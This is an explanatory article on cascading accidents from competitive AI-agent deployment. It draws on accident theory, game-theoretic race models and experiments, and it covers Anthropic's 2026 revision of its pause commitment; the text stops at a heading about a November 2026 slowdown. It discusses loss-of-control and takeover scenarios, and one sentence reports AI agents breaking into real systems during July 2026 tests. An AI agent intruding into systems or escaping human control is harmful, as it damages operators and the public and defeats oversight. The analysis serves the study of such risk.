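# Cascading accidents from competitive deployment of AI agents

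## What AI agents are and how accidents cascade

In the study of AI risk, "cascading accidents from competitive deployment" is a threat model, an account of how harm could come about. In this account, companies and states race to deploy AI agents, and the first serious harm is a series of smaller accidents, such as break-ins into computer systems, market disruptions and outages. No single accident is a catastrophe, but they could happen faster than people can repair the damage, and people could end up with less control over the systems than they had at the start. Much of the thinking behind this threat model predates modern AI and comes from sociologists and engineers who studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and chemical plants.

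An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) identifies this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. It also reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that agents became more autonomous over the same period.

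Suppose the owner of a small grocery asks an agent to restock whatever is running low. The agent reads the sales records, compares suppliers' prices, places the orders, pays, and emails a summary. Early on, it takes "40" to mean cases, but the owner counts in jars. Each later step works correctly but makes the mistake worse. The order goes through, the payment empties the account, and the rent payment bounces. Xing and Lin (2025) call this compounding error in *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of agents, and note that it can build up without the user's knowledge.

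The grocery order takes minutes, but a long-horizon task, such as moving a company's records to a new database, takes an agent hours or days of steps with little human review between them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "50% time horizon" as the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Debugging a complicated system counts as a long task because each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones, while a thousand one-hour problems do not, because many workers could split them up. This dependence between steps also lets an early mistake affect later work.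 Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent may do two working days of human work in a few hours, with few natural points for anyone to check it.

Competitive deployment means putting systems into use sooner, or with less testing, because a rival might do so first. The term does not cover a company that cuts testing out of carelessness alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the commercial version, in which a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

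Takeover, the most severe outcome in the threat model, means AI systems gaining power that people can no longer take back. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it would be. A week-long outage, however expensive, is neither loss of control nor takeover, so the threat model needs to explain how such an accident could lead to either.

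### Three claims

The account bundles together three claims, and evidence can support one while it sinks another.

1. Racing raises the rate of failures. Schedules, memos or testimony showing that someone cut a test to beat a rival would support this. Unhurried organisations that fail just as often would count against it.
2. Connection spreads failures. A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes further failures in connected systems. Investigators can often trace the links, or find that the fault stayed where it began.
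3. Repetition wears down trust and control. The evidence here lies in what people do after an accident, and whether they are more or less able to prevent the next one. In its strongest form this is the accumulative risk hypothesis, on which many smaller disruptions wear down resilience (a society's capacity to absorb a failure and recover) until one of them triggers an unrecoverable collapse.

### Normal accidents

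A well-developed theory supports the second claim. In 1979 the sociologist Charles Perrow agreed to write a position paper about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and he published the resulting theory in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) sorts systems along two dimensions.

One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can interact in so many ways that designers and operators cannot foresee them all. In a complex system, the parts sit close together, share components and feed back on one another, and operators learn the system's state indirectly, through instruments. In a linear system, by contrast, such as an assembly line, a stoppage in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

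The other dimension is tight coupling, which means a system's parts are connected with so little slack in time or capacity that a failure spreads before people can intervene. Steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and no substitutes are readily available. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so engineers can understand what broke and still be unable to stop what follows. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

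A normal accident is the kind to expect in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow (2012) writes in *Getting to Catastrophe* that even when everyone tries very hard to play safe, complexity lets two or more failures interact unexpectedly, and tight coupling turns the interaction into a cascade. Such accidents may be very rare, but they are called "normal" because the possibility is built into the system.

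The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence of events. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to release it but stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, because the panel light showed only that the power holding it open had gone off. Cooling water escaped as steam, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the reactor core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on the water level in a neighbouring tank, which looked high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted.

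The valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Most of that time was detection lag, the time between the start of a failure and the moment someone who can stop it recognizes it. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, someone who had just arrived had the insight that saved the rest of the core. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and thinks the staff would have handled any one of them easily on its own. The staff were following their training when they cut back the water.

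The radiation released had negligible effects on health. The roughly two million people around the plant received an average extra dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. According to the NRC, public fear and distrust increased afterwards, but so did oversight. The regulator posted at least two resident inspectors to each plant, operators got better training and instruments, and the industry set up a body to police itself. This complicates the third claim, because "trust and control" may not wear down together.

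Perrow's theory of normal accidents also applies without competition. In his pure case, there is no production pressure and nobody does anything seriously wrong. *Accidents, Normal* describes how competition puts firms under pressure to run plants "hotter, faster, bigger", which multiplies the small failures that can interact. Perrow does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle or Fukushima as normal accidents, because he judges that people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. The owner of the Fukushima plant eventually admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. A record of ignored warnings therefore suggests bad management rather than a normal accident, or else normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a warning sign as acceptable because earlier instances did no harm.

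In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues point out that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails, and that errors can spread and grow as agents interact. Xing and Lin describe an AI system as a stack of eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom to agents at the top. A fault can pass between agents in the same layer or move up and down the stack, and they expect it to move up more often because each layer depends on those beneath it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds a risk called "strong coupling", in which agents are so similar, and rely so readily on one another's actions, that a harmful pattern spreads quickly through the group. This differs from Perrow's tight coupling, which means a lack of slack, though one system could easily have both.

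These are reasons to expect cascades, but they don't show that a given deployment will have one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly argues that anyone applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment should describe the actual interactions. For example, the presence of an agent in the grocery doesn't determine how tightly that agent is coupled to the supplier. The coupling is loose if a clerk at the supplier confirms large orders the next morning, and tight if the supplier has its own agent that accepts, charges and ships within a minute.

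### Organisations that rarely fail

The main rival to Perrow's view is high-reliability organisation theory, which holds that serious accidents are not inevitable, because some organisations run complex and dangerous systems safely for decades. Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the theory began in the mid-1980s, when she and colleagues at Berkeley set out to study organisations that had many opportunities to fail but had not. They chose the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They found continuous training, crews who watched one another's work, and many ways to pass on a warning (a carrier had twenty kinds of communication device). Decisions were made by rank in routine operations, but in an emergency whoever knew most made them, whatever their rank.

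Roberts acknowledges that researchers have mostly studied organisations they already believe to be reliable, which makes it hard to tell what sets those organisations apart. The original studies covered subunits of larger organisations, and there is still little work on how one organisation's failure affects another. This last gap is serious for AI agents because nobody commands both the grocery and its supplier the way a captain commands a carrier.

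The theory is also difficult to apply to a race. Roberts's defining criteria for a high-reliability organisation include that it cannot easily trade safety for capacity, and that it is reluctant to learn by trial and error because it may not get another chance after the first error. A company that releases an agent early because a rival might get there first is making that trade. So the theory could be right about aircraft carriers and still offer little reassurance about competitive deployment.

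Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think both schools of thought go wrong by classifying whole industries. Perrow puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated accidentally and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he ranks as less prone to them, has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues also think that air traffic control, a favourite example of the high-reliability researchers, is not tightly coupled. Engineers deliberately loosened it by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them, and keeping enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

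This seems the most useful point in the debate because it treats coupling as a design choice. But slack usually makes a system less efficient, so a company racing its competitors has an obvious reason to cut it.

Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would bring one another down. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated, and Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* concedes that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". This was an easy test, though, because organisations everywhere had spent years repairing their systems for a date they knew in advance, and they were watching when it came.

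### Two illustrations with numbers

The figures here are invented, to show how the quantities behave. Say that each failure causes *m* further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to *m* more, those lead to *m*² more, and so on, and the expected total is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*), as long as *m* is below 1.

The expected total is 2 when *m* is 0.5 and 10 when *m* is 0.9. Once *m* reaches 1, each failure causes another on average and the expected total has no limit, although a real network has only so many parts that can fail.

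With *r* initial failures, the expected total is *r*/(1 − *m*). The first claim is mainly about *r*, which racing increases, and doubling *r* doubles the total. The second is about *m*, which connection increases, and raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the total by five. If human checks catch half of the onward failures, *m* drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and the expected total per initial failure drops from 10 to about 1.8. The third claim amounts to saying that *r* or *m* rises gradually from one accident to the next. The formula holds both fixed, and people may well reduce them after an accident frightens them.

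In a cascade, one firm's failure causes another's. Many systems can also fail at once because they share a component, such as a model or an update, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance that their agent fails badly in a given year. The expected number of failures that year is one, whether or not the firms share a model. If they fail independently, the chance of no failures is about 37%, and the chance that all 100 fail is one in 10²⁰⁰. If they all use one model, and a flaw in it hits either everyone or no one, the chance of no failures is 99%, and the chance that all 100 fail is 1%.

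When everybody relies on the same model, a record without accidents is weak evidence of safety, because there would be long periods without accidents even if the model had a flaw. A backup with the same flaw doesn't protect against it. Leveson and colleagues give the example of Challenger, whose managers launched in cold weather partly because each joint had a second rubber seal, and the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. For AI agents, the danger is still mostly inferred rather than observed. Bengio and colleagues, in the safety report, expect that agents built on the same model may fail together, but found limited evidence of this in deployed systems.

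We don't have a value of *m* for real accidents, so we use four questions to relate the documents about them to the three claims. First, do records of what the people involved wrote or decided show that competition was a cause, or do outsiders infer this only because rivals existed? Second, what warnings did people miss or set aside? Third, what path did the failure take as it spread, and how long did it run before someone who could stop it noticed? Fourth, did people afterwards correct the one fault, the way they worked, or nothing?

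## Why competitors accept more risk: models and an experiment

Firms that all dislike accidents can still make choices that lead to more of them, as in this small game with illustrative numbers. Two firms are each about to launch an AI agent. The first to launch wins a prize of 10, or they split it if they launch together. Either firm can spend an extra month on testing, which cuts its chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. An accident costs 100, of which the firm that caused it bears 20 and outsiders bear 80.

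If both firms test, each gets 5 from the prize and expects to lose 1 to accidents (5% of 20), which leaves 4. If both skip the test, the expected loss doubles to 2 and each is left with 3. If only one skips, it takes the whole prize of 10 and is left with an expected 8. The firm that tests launches a month late, wins nothing and still expects to lose 1.

| What the firm expects to earn | The rival tests | The rival skips |
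|---|---|---|
| The firm tests | 4 | −1 |
| The firm skips | 8 | 3 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm gets 4 more by skipping testing than by testing. So both firms skip and get 3 each, when they would have got 4 each if both had tested. The expected loss to outsiders rises from 8 to 16.

This result has two causes. The first is the contest, in which skipping wins a firm an extra 5 of the prize. If the firms split the prize regardless of who launched first, skipping would gain them nothing and both would test. The second is the hazard externality, the part of the danger created by one competitor that falls on others. Skipping adds five percentage points of accident risk, but this gives the firm an expected loss of only 1 because it bears only 20 of the damage. The extra risk would cancel out the extra prize only if the firm bore the full 100.

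### The first race model

The literature on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

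A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also costs it ε/*n*, since the team's own safety level matters only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

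*s* = μ/(*en*),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

When μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. Five teams each choose 0.3, and the chance is 70%. If the enmity, *e*, between two teams drops to 0.5, they take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams and the same values of μ and *e*, the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 50% if each team knows its own capability, and to 52% if every team knows every team's capability. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. However, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others.

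Emery-Xu partly disagrees in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In that model, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety drastically when they discover a narrow one.

### How much of the race is the contest?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule, and tries to separate the effects of the two drivers described in the small game. The model covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes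 to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all the labs stand to gain.

Going slower lets more safety research accumulate before each new level of capability. Gan calls the resulting reduction in danger "the value of a month". This value can be negative, because a slower lab also spends longer at each dangerous level. A lab accepts another month of delay if the value of that month exceeds a hurdle.

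1. With a common rule, all the labs move together and nobody gains on anybody else. The only cost of a month's delay is that the money arrives later, so the hurdle is the discount rate, 0.25% a month.
2. A lab choosing for itself counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because a third of its industry's stake is its own. This triples the hurdle to 0.75%. The added 0.50 is the hazard externality.
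3. The lab also gains on its rivals by arriving early. In Gan's contest, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. This adds another 7.5 points and brings the hurdle to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

In symbols, the racing hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the discount rate, κ the reward for arriving a month early, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. The results, including a takeoff length of 37 months that follows from Gan's formula, are:

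| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, no externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule that the contest explains depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the contest's two shares is 65%. The order matters this much because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every advantage of speed.

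Many of these figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based its figures on judgment. Gan also assumed the discount rate, the prize's share of the industry's value (half) and the growth of computing power (doubling every six months). The 50% research share is also an input, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose it. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make labs race this hard, but it can't show that real labs race.

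The result depends most on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when removed first, 20% when removed second, and 44% on average. Below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past the 50% share, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, but argues that a takeoff at full speed should be riskier than the futures those surveys covered. The finding about the contest depends on that argument, because the survey medians are below 12%.

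The 69-month figure also comes from a case in which the industry has almost stopped its capability research. If the common rule is allowed to delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, its best result is 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to about 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk is 4%.

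### Where the models agree and differ

It seems natural that more danger would make firms more careful, and in some models it does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk as long as the leading firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge has reached. Above it, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Let λ be the rate at which disasters strike, α the benefit to a firm of advancing, and β the harm to it when its rival advances. When λ is constant, there are three cases:

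- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and constant racing no longer is.

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Strictly between them, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing just loses its lead.

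*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a player holds back, because the follower is certain to perish and going first offers at least a slim chance of survival. Fudenberg and Koh's result differs because their leader's position determines the risk to both firms, so the leader becomes safer by holding back.

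Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) has negative expected value. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

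Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with the early model about the number of competitors. With a fixed pool of resources, more firms means more spending on speed and less on safety. In Gan's calibration, the risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53% for two to 75% for three and 81% for four. But Polborn (2025), an earlier paper written without the two co-authors, found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that adding more makes everybody less reckless. The models therefore support the claim that having a rival increases risk much better than the claim that each additional rival increases it further.

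According to UChicago Harris, if a firm can credibly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds a weaker effect. When one lab drops to the common-rule share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a binding rule would bring. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps, modest restraint by one lab can even make its rivals speed up. In Gan's model, an agreement that doesn't limit speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, doesn't slow the race.

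The models also seem to disagree about information. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals is dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. I think most of the disagreement comes from timing. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model choose only once, so they can use what they know to cut back on safety but not to reward restraint, whereas firms that watch each other over time can also reward restraint.

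More transparency between competitors can make things worse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that would each stop if the other did, but that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay and can't be sure the rival is rational. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

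### An experiment with people

These models describe what calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people compete in a race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more at once:

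| Points for the player in each round | The opponent plays Safe | The opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| The player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) times the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

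The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. People played Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% maximum, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first data, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The signs of the estimates suggest more Unsafe play at 10%, but a figure caption gives the opposite direction.

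The findings in the paper's title come from exploratory analyses run after these null results. An opponent's Unsafe move was the best predictor of what a player did next. For a player who had just played Safe and was about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. However, in a regression of the registered type, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimate is less than half as large and just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057). Some of the association may therefore reflect pairs in which both people liked to play Unsafe from the start.

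The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect is statistically significant only if the regression includes the player's first move (p = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate has the opposite sign, so being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

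More fundamentally, the experiment can't show that competition makes people take more risk, because every participant had a rival and every race had the same prize. Showing that would require a comparison group that played alone or for a shared prize. The experiment does provide some evidence that people in a race respond more to each other's risk-taking than to moderate changes in their own risk.

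### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, the kind of AI system that most agents run on, play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but the opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, was a poor predictor of the model's.

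These rates depend heavily on the prompt, so they don't reliably measure how cautious each model is. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing how willing the company's executive was to gamble, and Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. They also tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without keeping track of the race. In races with three to five models, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, though the payoffs also changed as the group grew.

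### One shared catastrophe or many small accidents

Most of these models concern a single catastrophe that ruins everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the 2013 model gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, and so assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's two models make a similar assumption. In the experiment, by contrast, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk.

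Break-ins and outages fall somewhere in between. A firm whose agent causes an outage may owe refunds, lose customers to the rival it was trying to beat, and halt its releases while engineers look for the fault. Cutting a test to save a month could then cost it three. This is a real objection to carrying the models' conclusions over to small accidents, and the two-firm game gives a rough idea of when it succeeds. Skipping the test gains a firm 5, so it stops paying once

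(increase in the accident chance) × (the firm's own loss) > 5.

When the test cuts the risk by only five percentage points, the firm's own loss has to exceed 100, ten times the prize, for testing to be worthwhile. If skipping the test raised the accident chance from 5% to 50%, a loss of 20 would be more than enough. Self-interest therefore gives a firm good reason to prevent frequent accidents that it pays for itself, but little reason to prevent rare ones whose costs fall on others.

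The total damage doesn't affect this calculation. If an accident cost 1,000 instead of 100, the firm would make the same choice as long as it still bore 20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion for much larger stakes, where the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter unsafe deployment but well-designed private liability does.

Cascades reduce the share of the harm that the firm bears. Suppose that every failure does the same damage and the firm pays only for its own. If *m* is again the average number of further failures that each one causes, the firm bears half of the total harm when *m* is 0.5, but only a tenth when *m* is 0.9. Closer connections between firms would therefore both spread failures and weaken the incentive to test.

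These models leave out accidents that firms survive and learn from. In Gan's model, safety knowledge comes from research and the passage of time, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it grows at a fixed rate. Real accidents also change what people believe about the danger. By Fudenberg and Koh's logic, a frightening accident could convince rivals that the risk is high enough to make a safe pace worth keeping, while a run of accidents that did little harm could convince them that it isn't and give them more reason to race.

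## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In the race models, firms cut back on safety because a rival might get ahead. Companies seldom put that reasoning in writing. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did so in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to stop developing its models if it couldn't make them safe enough.

### The promise and its footnote

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was the first AI company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) paired levels of dangerous capability with the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready.

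In 2023, a footnote in the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The policy therefore made allowance for competitors well before 2026, although many people took the promise to be binding.

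### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic still commits to its existing protections, known as ASL-3, against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). RAND's Security Level 4, a stronger standard meant to stop state-backed attackers, now appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

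Anthropic no longer promises to pause. Instead, it commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments".

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, like that of the two firms that both skip testing. If one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic changed its rule in anticipation of this situation, which it says "has not yet arisen" but considers likely enough to prepare for.

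Anthropic had reasons besides competition to rewrite the rule. The old version gave the company an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund also cite Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, on how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken. A company that finds its own rule too expensive has an obvious motive to blame its rivals, so competition may not be the full explanation. An executive did cite competition to the press, though, and is quoted in Semafor as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

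### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
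| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

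The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, when a firm has most reason to fear that caution will lose it the lead. A single careless competitor would also cancel the second commitment, which requires strong evidence about all competitors. Anthropic partly addressed this gap in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other cases too. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that the table doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to the company's judgment at the time.

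The second commitment resembles the safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's models, which is harder for firms to sustain when they can't see each other's progress. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### OpenAI's version of the exception

The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

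OpenAI's rule is closer to Anthropic's old footnote than to version 3.0. OpenAI starts from its full requirements and needs evidence about a rival to lower them. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic now starts from a lower level and adds stronger protections only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, because OpenAI's rule then keeps its full safeguards in place, while Anthropic's does not add the stronger protections.

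OpenAI's clause also has weaknesses. OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and being more protective than a rival is easy if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

### Was it a broken promise?

Critics complain that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding and didn't correct them. Williams and Freund think the promise was useful even if the company was unlikely to keep it. They argue that releasing a model without the required protections would have drawn public scrutiny, and that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company considered the danger serious. In their view, a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release won't get the same reaction. They also worry that companies that copied the original policy will weaken theirs without adopting the new reports. And if this is a collective action problem, they argue, Anthropic should, by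 its own logic, push harder for regulation.

Even so, they favour the change on balance. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and say why. Using the exception would tempt the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They consider dropping the promise and explaining why the most honest option.

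The policy was voluntary and Anthropic had revised it before, so it's hard to call the rewrite a breach of its terms. But Anthropic changed the rule instead of using the exception it had written for itself, so it never had to show that a particular rival had passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Critics have a stronger case on this point than when they claim the promise was unconditional.

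In Gan's model, a lone lab's restraint reduces risk about a quarter as much as a binding rule does, which gives some support to the defence that restraint by one firm achieves little. That reduction is still worth having, however, and Anthropic makes the stronger claim that pausing alone could leave the world *less* safe. For that to be true, the lab that pauses probably has to be more careful than those that overtake it, or its safety research has to benefit everyone. Gan's model can't settle whether Anthropic is right, because all its labs devote the same share of their computing power to safety.

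The documents establish that Anthropic cited competition when it removed a safeguard, which is more than outsiders can usually show. They don't show that the rewrite caused an accident. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, and the promise concerned catastrophic risks from more capable models. Hacking had never been a formal category in the policy, only something the company was assessing. Keeping the old rule might not have prevented an ordinary break-in. AI agents did break into real systems during tests in July 2026, five months after the rewrite, but that isn't evidence that the rewrite was to blame.

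### The slowdown of November 2026

Nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures on 30 November in an essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

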